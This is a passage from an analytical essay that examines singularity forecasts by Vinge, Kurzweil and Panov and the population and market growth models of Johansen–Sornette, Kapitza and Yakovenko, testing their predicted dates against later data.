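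He based his expectation of a fast change on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as quickly as natural selection allows. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that run such simulations much faster would make the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He expected the transition to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and wondered what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it began.

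Vinge's Singularity, though, is a claim about knowledge. Once it arrives, he wrote, "our models must be discarded" because a different reality has taken over. We forecast what people will do from a rough idea of what they want and what options they have. If the main actors can think of options that we can't, that method fails, and we can no longer rely on any trend that depends on their choices. Vinge's evidence came from his fellow science-fiction writers. Those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years in the future, but now they ran into "an opaque wall across the future" quite close to the present.

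In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from about a dozen writers, many of whom attacked the claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson argued that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. In his published replies, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still found the strong claim intuitively more likely, but he defended a milder one, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also stressed that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, and that he had never meant that anything would become infinite.

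Chess illustrates Hanson's point, since a beginner playing a grandmaster can predict the result but not the moves. The concession also weakens the case for a single event. A future that is completely unknowable after some moment has a clear boundary, but understanding can decline gradually, in one field after another, with no single date when prediction ends.

Hanson thought the central problem was timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would accept that another billion years of technical progress might make our descendants incomprehensible to us, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman mind. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge still thought a singularity the most likely outcome and expected AI to pass human ability with "shocking suddenness". In a 2008 interview in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he discussed a "hard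 take-off" of perhaps a hundred hours, which he knew to be a minority view and found unsettling. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer, and if it took years, people's choices could shape the result.

Unlike most forecasters, Vinge described what it would look like if he were wrong. In that scenario, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. In 1998 he added "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a tongue-in-cheek rule that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware doubled at regular intervals, software would improve in equal steps, and there would be no runaway. He proposed watching how engineers built very large systems. He would bet on stagnation if they kept to deterministic software engineering, but thought the Singularity was probably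 coming if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. Today's neural networks, whose developers train them instead of writing out their rules, fit the second description fairly well, though this supports his view of how the Singularity would arrive more than his view of how fast.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Answering questions about his 2005 book, Kurzweil described a merger of people with their technology as "just the precursor" to the Singularity. He said the Singularity would come when machine intelligence redesigned itself too quickly for unenhanced humans to follow. He set the date at 2045 and predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when the book came out.

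The feedback resembles Good's, but the curve is different. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. That total is enormous but finite, because an exponential curve has no singularity, and no point on it differs in kind from any other. By this rule, the rate of progress would be about 23 times its 2000 level in 2045 and about 45 times in 2055. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he adds that the exponential growth of information technology is speeding up, but even that need not produce an endpoint, as the table's second row shows.

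Kurzweil agrees that nothing becomes infinite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see from outside. He chose "difficult" over "impossible", so his view differs somewhat from Vinge's opaque wall and is consistent with his detailed forecasts for the decades in question.

The date therefore depends on the level of computing power he chose. According to Kurzweil, many measures of information technology double about every year, and at that pace a thousandfold increase takes ten years. A threshold of a million times human intelligence would have put the Singularity in 2035, and a trillion would have put it in 2055. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a related objection: Kurzweil predicts momentous events for the early 2030s, and it is unclear why those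 wouldn't already count as a profound and disruptive transformation. It also notes that he compares the hardware produced in a single year with all human brains, when he should use the total hardware in existence. Kurzweil's distinction between the precursor and the Singularity partly answers the first objection, since it reserves the name for the stage at which unenhanced people can no longer follow what is happening, but it doesn't explain why that stage requires a billion times human intelligence.

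Another objection, from Bess in *Appendix L*, goes too far. Kurzweil claims that at the year 2000's rate, the whole twentieth century's progress would take 20 years. As progress speeds up, the same amount takes 14 years, then 7, and so on, which Bess considers absurd if taken literally. If the intervals kept halving, they would run out in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive batches of 20 years' progress at the 2000 rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and these intervals never add up to a final date. Kurzweil can avoid the absurdity this way, but then he has no mathematical reason to single out 2045.

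His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the date and calls the term a metaphor, but it describes the threshold differently. According to Smith's *Times of Israel* blog post, the 2005 book described the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions, while the 2024 book describes the "core" of the definition as an expansion "millions-fold". The new figure may refer to individual minds and the old one to humanity as a whole, so the books don't necessarily contradict each other, but it's odd that the year stayed the same.

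The 2024 book also says that people will enhance their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens. If so, only those who refuse enhancement would experience a break. Everyone else would improve along with their machines, and 2045 would feel much like 2044.

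## The singularity as a period of concentrated crises

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all expected the arrival of machines more capable than people to cause the break. Panov starts from the list of turning points instead, and his argument does not depend on any particular cause. He writes that the singularity "is not a single point in time" but covers approximately the first half of the twenty-first century. He expects the laws of evolution and the course of history to change dramatically then.

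Panov's argument for a period of crises does not depend on AI. In *Перспективы искусственного интеллекта и теорема Пенроуза*, a talk on the prospects of artificial intelligence, Panov (2018) concluded that nothing yet pointed to strong AI, roughly a machine with general human intelligence, in the foreseeable future. Progress in AI since then has made that judgement outdated.

### A crisis behind every turning point

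In Panov's model, each turning point begins with an evolutionary crisis, which a phase transition then overcomes. The clearest example is the oxygen crisis, when cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen. The oxygen poisoned many of the microbes then alive, and organisms that could live with it took over.

If every transition is a response to a crisis and the intervals between transitions keep shrinking, crises must also become more frequent. They would cluster near the critical date, a concentration Panov calls "a crisis of crises".

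Panov also infers that the law these transitions have followed is about to end. His list is scale-invariant, so any stretch of it looks much like any other when the time axis is rescaled. This pattern has held for about four billion years, but it can't continue past the critical date, so another law has to replace it. Panov calls the infinite rate at that date a mathematical artefact and considers only the change of law real. He supports the timing by noting that von Foerster's population curve, Kapitza's later work on population and Vinge's forecast all give nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because Panov's list partly follows Kapitza's, and Vinge fitted no curve to past transitions.

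If the pattern is real, the arithmetic implies a change of law, but it implies a crowding of crises only if every entry on the list is a crisis, and some are doubtful. Panov's entry for 1950 describes workers in industrial countries moving from material production into information and services, and it mentions no crisis. The death of the dinosaurs raises a different problem. Panov's sources, as listed in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), include the 1980 paper that attributed the extinction to an asteroid. An asteroid impact is certainly a crisis, but evolution didn't produce it, and there is no reason to expect impacts at shrinking intervals. Turning points could therefore become more frequent without crises doing the same.

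### Why the usual recovery might fail

Panov thinks life and society got through earlier crises through "surplus diversity". Belda, in a Spanish account of Panov's work, defines this as forms of organisation that play no important part in the current phase and bring no noticeable advantage. When a crisis comes, a few of these forms resolve it, and the next phase develops around them.

Panov gives science as an example. The ancient world had elements of the scientific method, but philosophy, religion and art were its leading ways of understanding things. Science became important only when it helped Europe out of an agrarian crisis in the late Middle Ages, and it later drove the first industrial revolution.

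He expects the coming crisis to differ from earlier ones because it will be global. In a passage that TRANSCEND (2022) prints in English, he writes that civilisation could always sacrifice its less flexible subsystems and pass the leadership to more progressive ones, so when one society declined, another carried on. Near the singularity, no society stands outside the crises. Selection then moves from societies on one planet to civilisations in the galaxy, and if one planet's civilisation fails, those on other planets continue.

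This argument works well for a disaster that strikes everywhere at once, such as a large nuclear war. It works less well for slower crises, because surplus diversity can exist within a society as well as in a separate one. In Panov's example, science developed inside the societies that it later transformed. A single global civilisation can also hold many unused ideas, technologies and institutions, which give it the means to change from within even without an unaffected society elsewhere as a backup.

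### How closely the crises would bunch

A simple illustrative series, not meant as a forecast, shows how quickly transitions crowd together under a law like Panov's. In it, the last transition came in 1950, the critical date is Kurzweil's 2045, and the time left until then shrinks by a factor of 3 at each step.

| Transition | Years left before 2045 | Years until the next transition |
|---|---|---|
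| 1950 | 95 | 63 |
| about 2013 | 32 | 21 |
| about 2034 | 11 | 7 |
| about 2041 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| about 2044 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Someone born just after the 1950 transition could finish a career before the next one, while someone born in 2013 would live through three transitions by age 31.

Real transitions take time, though. Suppose that none can take less than τ (tau) years, and that one must finish before the next begins. If L years are left at one transition, L/α are left at the next, so the interval between them is

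L − L/α = L(α − 1)/α

This interval must be at least τ, which means that the pattern can continue only while

L ≥ τα/(α − 1)

If τ is 20 years and α is 3, the limit is 30 years. In the toy series, the 21-year phase that starts in 2013 just fits, but the seven-year phase that starts in 2034 does not, so the pattern has to break by then.

Transitions might also overlap. The limit would then mark the point after which each transition is still under way when the next begins, which gives "a crisis of crises" a fairly exact meaning. Transitions that began just before 2045 would take up to 20 years to finish, so the disturbance would last about 50 years, from 2015 to 2065.

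The next table gives the limit for other values. The first two ratios are those of the Modis–Kurzweil list and Panov's list.

| Shortest possible transition (τ) | α = 2.1 | α = 2.67 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19 years | 16 years | 15 years |
| 20 years | 38 years | 32 years | 30 years |
| 40 years | 76 years | 64 years | 60 years |

The width depends far more on τ than on α, and Panov's list is little help in estimating τ. The date ranges in the list, which Korotayev reproduces, shrink along with the intervals. They are 3,000 years for the Neolithic revolution, 300 for the first great empires and the philosophers of the Axial Age, 100 for printing and manufacture, and 10 for steam and electricity. Each range covers about 5 to 25 percent of the time then remaining until a critical date of 2027. Some of these ranges may reflect uncertain dating as much as real duration, but they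 show no sign of a minimum. If transitions could keep shortening in proportion to the intervals, they would never overlap.

The argument that the transition must last some minimum time needs other grounds. Children take about twenty years to grow up, and power stations, school systems and constitutions often last longer than that. These limits apply to changes that people have to carry out or get used to. The machines I. J. Good described could redesign one another without waiting for a new generation, so at least some of these limits would not apply to them.

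Panov's half-century is a judgement about how long such a change takes, not a result of the curve fitting. The margins of error, 2004 plus or minus 15 years in Panov's work and 2015 plus or minus 15 to 20 in Belda's account, measure how uncertain the critical date is rather than how long the transition lasts. Even the predicted date of a one-minute earthquake can have a margin of fifty years.

### Other routes to a long transition

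Several writers arrive at a transition of similar length without counting crises. Grinin and Grinin use the history of technology to describe a "Cybernetic Revolution" that began in the 1950s and will continue until the 2070s. They consider it the third great revolution in production, after the agrarian and industrial revolutions. Its first phase lasted until the 1990s and brought automation, synthetic materials and electronics. These technologies spread and improve in the middle phase. Grinin expects the final phase, from the 2030s to the 2070s, to bring self-regulating systems that can operate without human intervention in a cluster of fields that includes medicine, 3D printing, biotechnology and robotics. In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022) use the same theory to measure the speed of technological progress throughout history.

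The scheme can treat a burst of separate transitions on Panov's list as stages of a single process. Its industrial revolution lasts about 360 years, from the last third of the fifteenth century to the first third of the nineteenth. Panov lists two transitions at roughly the start and end of that period, one for printing and manufacture and one for steam and electricity. His entries for 1950 and 1991 both fall within the scheme's Cybernetic Revolution.

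The three production revolutions also get shorter, but not by a constant factor. The agrarian revolution took about 9,000 years, from the first hoe farming to the end of its final phase some 3,000 years ago. The industrial revolution was about 25 times shorter, and the cybernetic revolution will be only 3 times shorter than the industrial one if it ends on schedule. Nobody could confidently calculate a critical date from these three lengths, so the forecast for the 2070s depends on the theory of phases and on a reading of current technology.

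The Global Scenario Group, an international body that convened in 1995 to study long-range futures, calls the present era the "planetary phase of civilization", in which the economy, communications and social organisation become global and shared risks bind the world into one system. The Group estimates that each era has been about a tenth as long as the one before, with the Stone Age lasting roughly 100,000 years, early civilisation 10,000 and modernity 1,000. A planetary phase of about a century would fit this pattern.

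Three round numbers are weak evidence of a pattern, though. Panov's list dates stone tools to almost two million years ago, and many historians would say modernity has lasted about 500 years, so the factor of ten disappears. The Group's description of the world is more persuasive than its arithmetic, since a bank failure, a virus or a drought can now do damage on several continents. In the Group's account, present institutions and values might persist, society might break down, or a worldwide citizens' movement might help build new institutions around solidarity and care for the environment.

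*About the Singularity in Biological and Social Evolution* (Malkov, 2020) challenges Panov most directly, with a different interpretation of the curve itself. In this account, a revolutionary innovation opens up a larger ecological niche, and strong positive feedbacks then drive hyperbolic growth. Later the growth stalls, and the system settles into a new state and develops slowly until the next breakthrough. This cycle repeats many times. Hyperbolic growth therefore indicates that a transition is already under way, and the singular date marks its end.

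On this view, the transition begins before the critical date. Panov centres the disturbance on that date, while Malkov places most of it earlier. How much comes afterwards is less clear. In Malkov's *Regimes with exacerbation in the history of mankind*, the singular point ends only the initial phase of the process and begins its final stage, which would leave much of the change still to come.

Malkov also argues that the direct analogue of the present is the Axial Age, which he dates from the eighth century BC to the beginning of our era. Panov treats that age as one entry on a list whose end has no precedent, whereas Malkov treats it as an earlier case of what is happening now, and one that societies survived. Population figures give Malkov some support, since most estimates for AD 1000 are not much higher than those for AD 1, as one would expect if growth had stalled. But one earlier case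 is weak evidence, and the Axial Age did not involve the whole world. A collapse in one region still left others untouched, a safeguard that Panov thinks we have lost.

### Linked crises or simultaneous ones

Many things are changing at once. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire list major transitions in demography, energy use, the environment, economic convergence and global interdependence. They add that rapid change often limits the horizon for decisions to about five years.

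A list like this doesn't show that the transitions are connected. If a new one begins every 20 years and each takes a century, five will be under way at any time, even if none affects the others. The crowding in the toy series doesn't require interaction either. Transitions only have to start more often than they finish, and Panov's formula has no term for the effect of one on another.

Panov suggests some links in words. Societies use up irreplaceable resources while their weapons grow more powerful, so a shortage that once led to a local war could lead to a far worse one. A second link involves science. He expects an "information crisis", a term he takes from the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, because the number of scientists and publications had been doubling every 10 to 15 years and could not keep doing so. Lem calculated in 1963 that, at the pace of growth at the time, everyone on Earth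 would be a scientist within about 50 years.

Panov adds a feedback loop. Each new problem costs more to solve than the last, so discoveries become rarer. The public then loses interest and governments cut funding, which makes discoveries rarer still. Since he counts on scientific knowledge to help with many of the other crises, a collapse in research would make them harder to overcome. This causal link shows how a group of crises could be worse than the sum of its members. But the loop depends on research getting steadily more expensive, and Panov saw no prospect of strong AI when he described it. If machines make discoveries cheaper, the loop could run in reverse.

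Links can also soften a crisis. Falling birth rates, one of the great transitions of the period, strain pension systems but reduce pressure on land, energy and the climate. Anyone who wants to show that the crises form a single system has to count the helpful links as well as the harmful ones.

If the crises are linked rather than merely simultaneous, trouble in one field should regularly come before trouble in another, and solving one problem should make the rest easier to solve. A list with a single date for each transition can't show either effect. Each harmful link is plausible on its own, but nobody in this literature has yet measured their combined strength.

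### Could a period with loose edges be wrong?

In the passage that TRANSCEND prints, Panov explains that his analysis can't predict the new path of history and only rules out evolution continuing to accelerate as before. That part of his claim can hardly fail, whatever happens this century, because no process can keep to that pattern past its critical date. His claims about the dates and the crises, however, could be wrong.

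Estimates of when the period begins and ends vary. In 2015 Panov wrote that we were already in the time of the singularity, but the abstract of a 2020 chapter by Panov describes a crisis that our societies are "just now entering". According to Belda, Nazaretyan said in 2006 that the critical phase would end within two or three decades. Even writers on the cybernetic revolution disagree about its length. *The Cybernetic Revolution* dates it from the 1930s to the end of this century.

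| Account | What defines the period | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Panov | Concentration of evolutionary crises | about 2000–2050 |
| Nazaretyan, in 2006 | Critical phase of civilisation | ends 2026–2036 |
| Grinin and Grinin | Revolution in production | 1950s–2070s |
| *The Cybernetic Revolution* | Revolution in production | 1930s–2100 |
| Global Scenario Group | Worldwide interdependence | about 100 years, if the pattern holds |

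The longest of these dated periods covers about 170 years, and the shortest fully dated one covers about 50. Each includes the time when its author was writing. People can easily feel that they live in the middle of a great transition, and periods this long make that feeling hard to refute.

Zubkov's *Nonlinear Development, Singular and Post-singular Phases of Humankind Development* describes a present "zone of singularity" in which the concentration and severity of crises rise nonlinearly. Testing this requires deciding what counts as a crisis and how to measure its severity, and the result could depend on the measure. For example, Panov himself accepts Nazaretyan's finding that bloodshed per head has fallen over history even as weapons have become deadlier.

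The phrase "crisis of crises" also appears in other theories. Oleinikov (2021), in *Сингулярность постиндустриального общества*, applies it to capitalist society at the height of its development. For Panov, it is the end of a pattern that started with the first cells. The same war or financial crash could be evidence for both theories, although they differ on what is ending.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, perhaps the most dangerous moment so far, came almost four decades before Panov's half-century begins. Nazaretyan, whom TRANSCEND quotes on the crisis, could find no other case in which the fate of humanity was at stake over so short a time, 13 days. A supporter could reply that the period's edges are approximate, but if they can move by forty years, the period could cover most of a century on either side of its centre. The crisis also shows that a long period can contain very sudden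 dangers, so a drawn-out transition isn't necessarily gentle.

Panov's own numbers allow a stricter test, because the time from any transition to the critical date should be 1.6 times the time to the next transition. His Russian list ends in 1991. Adding 2022, when ChatGPT brought AI to a mass public, would put the critical date at about 2041, within the half-century he predicts, which ends in 2050. If the transition after 1991 instead comes later than about 2028, the critical date falls after 2050.

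Panov could pass this test even if a transition came late or never came, because he predicts that the old law will break during these decades and could count either outcome as the break. To prevent this, he would have to say in advance how late is too late, and someone else would have to decide what counts as a transition.

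## A sharp change smoothed over decades

Panov dismissed the infinite rate at the critical date as a mathematical artefact and kept only the change of law. Physicists have long treated infinities this way. When a formula goes to infinity at some temperature or moment, matter often does change its behaviour there. But measurements show a rounded peak, because every real sample has a limited size and friction slows every real motion. Applied to history, this means the transition has a definite centre but takes decades to pass.

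In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) compares population growth to the behavior of certain crystals. As these crystals approach a critical temperature, their response to an electric field rises along a hyperbola, much as world population did over time. In theory, the response becomes infinite at the critical temperature, where the crystal changes into a new state. In measurements on several materials, the response falls below the hyperbola shortly before that point and passes through a finite maximum, but the crystal still changes state.

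### A curve with quickening ripples

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had studied earthquakes and stock market crashes, applied this idea to human society as a whole. Their 2001 paper, *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, uses UN population figures from the year 0 to 1998, estimates of world output over the same period, and six stock indices, including the Dow Jones average extended back to 1790. All of them curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line.

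The formula they fitted is

p(t) = A + B(t* − t)^z

where p is the quantity, t* is the critical date, and A and B are constants. The exponent z is negative in most of their fits, and a value of −1 gives von Foerster's hyperbola. They derived the formula from the idea that technology lets the Earth support more people as their number rises. If this capacity grows faster than in proportion to population, the growth rate rises with some positive power of population, and any such power, however small, produces a critical date.

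For output and share prices, they fitted the formula to the logarithm of the data to limit the effect of inflation. This makes the curve for the index itself far steeper, because if its logarithm follows a simple hyperbola, each halving of the time left doubles the logarithm and so squares the index. The economic and population curves therefore follow different growth laws, even where they share a critical date.

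The data also did not determine that date precisely. Many values of t* fitted almost equally well, so Johansen and Sornette first chose a few dates by hand, from 2030 to 2060, and found acceptable fits for all of them. When they estimated the date by computer instead, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index.

To narrow the range they added ripples to the curve:

p(t) = A + (t* − t)^z [B + C cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

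C sets the height of the ripples, ω (omega) their spacing and φ (phi) their starting point. Because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, each ripple is shorter than the last by a constant factor, e^(2π/ω). In the best fit, ω is 6.3 and the factor is 2.7. A ripple that begins 1,500 years before the critical date ends about 550 years before it, and the next two end about 200 and about 75 years before it. Such patterns, called log-periodic oscillations, appear in models of cracking materials and collapsing stars, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them in share prices before crashes.

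The factor of 2.7 is almost the same as Panov's α, the ratio by which the time left shrinks between his turning points. But the population data are too thin to show that the two records share a rhythm. The formula has seven adjustable numbers and is fitted to fewer than twenty data points, only four of which cover the first 1,500 years. Johansen and Sornette also note that the figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical model. Adding the ripples cuts the typical error to about a quarter of its earlier size, but it also adds three adjustable numbers, which can reduce the error a lot by themselves when there are so few points.

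### Eight versions of the population data

Johansen and Sornette tested the population result by refitting the rippled curve to eight versions of the data. They removed up to three points from the start or the end, and in one version they added a point for October 1999, the UN's date for the world population reaching six billion.

| Years covered | Critical date | Years from the last data point to the critical date |
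|---|---|---|
| 0–1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 0–1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 0–1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 0–1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 0–1999 | 2062 | 62 |
| 1000–1998 | 2053 | 55 |
| 1250–1998 | 2059 | 61 |
| 1500–1998 | 2058 | 60 |

They set aside the first row as a clear outlier and summarised the other seven as 2052 ± 10. This is the range from 2043 to 2062, written as a rounded midpoint and margin. The margin is not a statistical error, and the versions are not independent tests, because they share most of their points.

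Removing the oldest figures leaves the critical date between 2053 and 2059, but moving the last data point from 1970 to 1999 shifts it from 2034 to 2062. The critical date therefore stays roughly 60 years ahead of the data, whereas a real date should stay fixed as evidence accumulates.

The slowdown itself probably causes the drift. Johansen and Sornette say that the growth rate of world population peaked in 1970, at 2.1 percent a year. Later figures reflect slowing growth, and a curve that can only accelerate has to place its singularity later to fit them. By this reasoning, the version that stops in 1970 is the least affected by the slowdown, but Johansen and Sornette excluded it.

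Their other fits gave a wider range of dates. A second solution for the rippled population curve gave 2079. For the Dow, five solutions passed their tests, with critical dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The typical errors of the first two differ by about one part in ten thousand, which is too little to favor either date. The dates 2007 and 2009 fall on either side of the worst financial crisis of the period, but those two solutions fit the data least well. Johansen and Sornette also mention a separate analysis of economic crises in Western history, by Nottale, Chaline and Grou, which gave 2080 ± 30. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that, for population alone, a critical date of 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent changes from about −1 to −1.17.

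### The spinning coin

Johansen and Sornette use the example of a spinning coin to argue that the slowdown in population growth, already visible by 2001, does not refute a curve that accelerates to infinity. As a coin settles towards the table, it wobbles faster and faster. In the ideal equations, it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time and then lies still. Air drag and contact with the table limit a real coin's acceleration near the end, but it still goes abruptly from spinning to rest.

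They add a second cause of rounding, the finite-size effect. Only idealised systems without limits can reach a sharp infinity. The Earth is finite, so the population curve had to bend before t*. They therefore read the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that humanity has entered the transition, about 80 years before the critical date. Because 80 years is about 4 percent of the two-thousand-year record, they call the change "still rather sharp".

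The 4 percent figure depends on where the record begins. It would be more than a fifth if the record began in 1700 and less than 1 percent if it began in 10,000 BC.

The coin also changes more abruptly than population did. It keeps accelerating until a fraction of a second before it stops, whereas population growth stopped accelerating more than fifty years ago, and the population has more than doubled since. Johansen and Sornette don't identify what acts as friction on population, so their comparison doesn't explain why birth rates fell in the 1970s instead of the 1870s or the 2040s.

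### How growth can explode in combination

If population, output and share prices really do approach the same critical date, something should connect them. Johansen and Sornette offer a model from growth economics in which technology A and capital K feed each other:

dA/dt = bA^θ K^β

dK/dt = aA^(1−α) K^α

The constants a and b set the overall speed. The exponent θ (theta) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge, and β measures how strongly capital, such as laboratories and machines, contributes to research. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly capital contributes to ordinary production.

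Suppose that θ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. If capital never changed, technology would grow as roughly the 3.3rd power of time, which is slower than exponential growth. If technology never changed, capital would also grow more slowly than exponentially. When both grow, though, capital roughly keeps pace with technology. Replacing K with a multiple of A in the first equation turns its right-hand side into A^(θ+β), or A^1.2. As in Kendiukhov's model, an exponent above 1 produces a finite-time singularity, so the two explode together although neither would alone. The general condition is

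θ + β > 1

With β at 0.2 the sum would be 0.9, and there would be no critical date.

This calculation holds population fixed. To let it vary, Johansen and Sornette follow a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which output per person stays at subsistence level and every gain in production supports more people. Population then rises in step with capital, and the equations explode under an even weaker condition, that research benefits to some degree from more people or more capital.

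This model explains why population and output might have accelerated together for most of history, when better harvests meant more surviving children. But it assumes that greater wealth leads to more people, and in recent decades growing wealth has gone together with smaller families. Once wealth no longer increases population, the model gives no reason to expect population and output to share a critical date, and the economy could keep accelerating while population levels off.

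Johansen and Sornette go further, arguing that no innovation of the familiar kind, such as a technology for mining the oceans, could postpone the end of the present era, because innovation drives growth towards the singularity. This follows from the equations as long as the exponents stay the same. As in Solomonoff's model, the singularity would disappear if the difficulty of making discoveries rose fast enough.

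### The forecasts and what happened

Johansen and Sornette extended their best Dow curve beyond 2000, when the index stood at about 11,000. The curve reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. They noted that these values were close to the claims of several popular investment books of the time, including *Dow 36,000*.

The Dow ended 2020 at about 30,600, a record close at the time. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, so the first forecast was a few years early. The index began 2026 at about 48,000, less than half the level in the second forecast. To go from 40,000 in 2020 to 100,000 in 2026, it would have had to grow by about 16.5 percent a year.

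| Period | Forecast | Dow Jones average |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 36,000–40,000 | never closed above about 30,600 |
| 2026 | 100,000 | about 48,000 at the start of the year |

The Dow curve missed by a moderate amount because it was the least steep of the economic fits. The S&P index stood at about 1,400 in 2000, and the simple curves with a critical date of 2060 put it at nearly five million by 2025. Those with earlier dates put it higher. The actual figure was a little under 7,000. The population curves also overshot. Even the one with a singularity as late as 2078 gives more than 12 billion people for 2026.

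Johansen and Sornette did warn readers to take the Dow extrapolation with a "hand-full of salt" close to the singularity, where finite-size effects take over. But if the transition began 80 years before t*, all these forecasts fall inside it, when by their own account the old law was already breaking down. A theory of rounded singularities can't be tested on the transition years until it specifies the shape of the rounding.

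### Kapitza's cutoff

Sergei Kapitza, the physicist whose periods of history Panov drew on, did specify a shape. On a simple hyperbola the number of people added each year is C/(t* − t)², which goes to infinity at t*. Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-up and After*, a report to the Club of Rome, puts one more term in the bottom of the fraction:

dN/dt = C/((t₁ − t)² + τ²)

Here t₁ is the year at the centre of the transition and τ is a time constant. When the centre is centuries away, τ² is tiny by comparison and growth follows the old hyperbola. At the centre the first term vanishes, and the yearly increase peaks at C/τ² instead of becoming infinite. It then falls as a mirror image of its rise.

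Kapitza's best fit sets t₁ to 2000, τ to 45 years and C to 173 billion. The yearly increase then peaks at about 86 million people. It is half that size in 1955 and 2045, and Kapitza takes the 90 years between them as the width of the demographic transition. The population triples in that time, from 3 billion to 9 billion. Its limit is about 12 billion, and the model reaches 90 percent of that only in about 2136.

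Kapitza estimates that the ninety-year transition takes up roughly one fifty-thousandth of the time since human ancestors appeared, yet about a tenth of all the people who have ever lived will experience some of it. He calls it a shock wave that could hardly happen faster, because people inherit knowledge and customs from the previous generation through a long childhood and education. Society therefore can't transform itself much faster than its members live and die. In this account, the length of a human life smooths out the singularity, and shortages of food or energy play no decisive part.

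The idea is plausible, but the figure of 45 years gives it little support, because nearly any time constant from such fits could be matched to some span of a human life. Kapitza obtained τ by fitting the curve to population data and then interpreted it as an effective human lifespan. His own table of alternative fits includes values from 25 to 55 years, with population limits between 10 and 25 billion, and most of those values would also pass for the length of a generation or an active life. Yakovenko fits a different curve, finds a τ of 32 years, doubles it to 64, and also compares the result to a human life.

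### The model against the UN figures

dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026) gives the UN's current estimate as about 8.3 billion people. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerung wächst bis 2084 auf 10,3 Milliarden. Und was dann?* (2026). The table sets these numbers, and the historical figures that Kapitza used, beside his model.

| Year | Kapitza's model (billions) | Estimate or UN projection (billions) |
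|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 2000 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 2026 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| 2084 | 10.2 | 10.3 (peak) |
| 2100 | 10.5, still rising | past the peak |

For a formula with three constants, this is a remarkably good forecast. Twenty years after publication it is about 2 percent too low.

The model is less accurate on the speed of growth. Its growth rate peaks at 1.6 percent in 1981, but the real rate reached 2.1 percent around 1970. The yearly increase in population it predicts peaks in 2000, about a decade late. Kapitza deliberately left out the burst of growth between 1950 and 1970, so his curve smooths over the sharpest part of the change.

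Kapitza and the UN disagree more about what comes afterwards. In Kapitza's model, the population levels off but never falls, because his formula always adds people. The UN expects a slow decline after the 2080s. Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying, but a UN forecast suggests* (2026) attributes this to women having about one child fewer on average than in 1990. Yakovenko recounts that in its 2022 report the UN still expected the population to stay near its maximum until 2100, and that the 2024 report was the first to make the peak its main message.

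Yakovenko also argues that Kapitza rounded off the wrong quantity. On a graph of one divided by population, the figures from about 1800 to 2000 form a nearly straight line that reaches zero in 2030. If 2030 is the critical date, a curve centred on 2000 must be wrong. Yakovenko therefore rounds off the population itself:

N = C/√((t* − t)² + τ²)

This gives a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a fall as steep as the rise, to 5.8 billion in 2062.

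That forecast is already failing. The UN's estimate for 2026 is above the predicted maximum, four years before the peak is due. Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, but his curve also grows too slowly, adding fewer than 30 million people in 2026, while the real increase is about 70 million a year. The predicted fall is even harder to believe. Yakovenko's curve loses 29 percent of the population in 32 years. At today's death rate of around 8 per thousand, a world with no births would lose less than a quarter in that time. An ageing world will have a higher death rate, but births would still have to almost stop. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late and considers that delay minuscule on the scale of history.

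Yakovenko extends the argument to carbon dioxide, whose concentration in the air rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. Kapitza's formula fits this record well with a τ of 40 years, and the fitted curve has yearly emissions peaking in 2030. Yakovenko fixed that date before fitting the rest of the curve, so the shared date is not independent evidence.

In these three attempts, the centre of the transition depends heavily on the form of smoothing. Johansen and Sornette use no smoothing and place it in the 2050s. Smoothing the population curve moves it to 2030, and smoothing the curve of yearly increase moves it to 2000. Kapitza himself notes this shift. His hyperbola had its singularity in 2025 before he added τ.

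### How wide the change is

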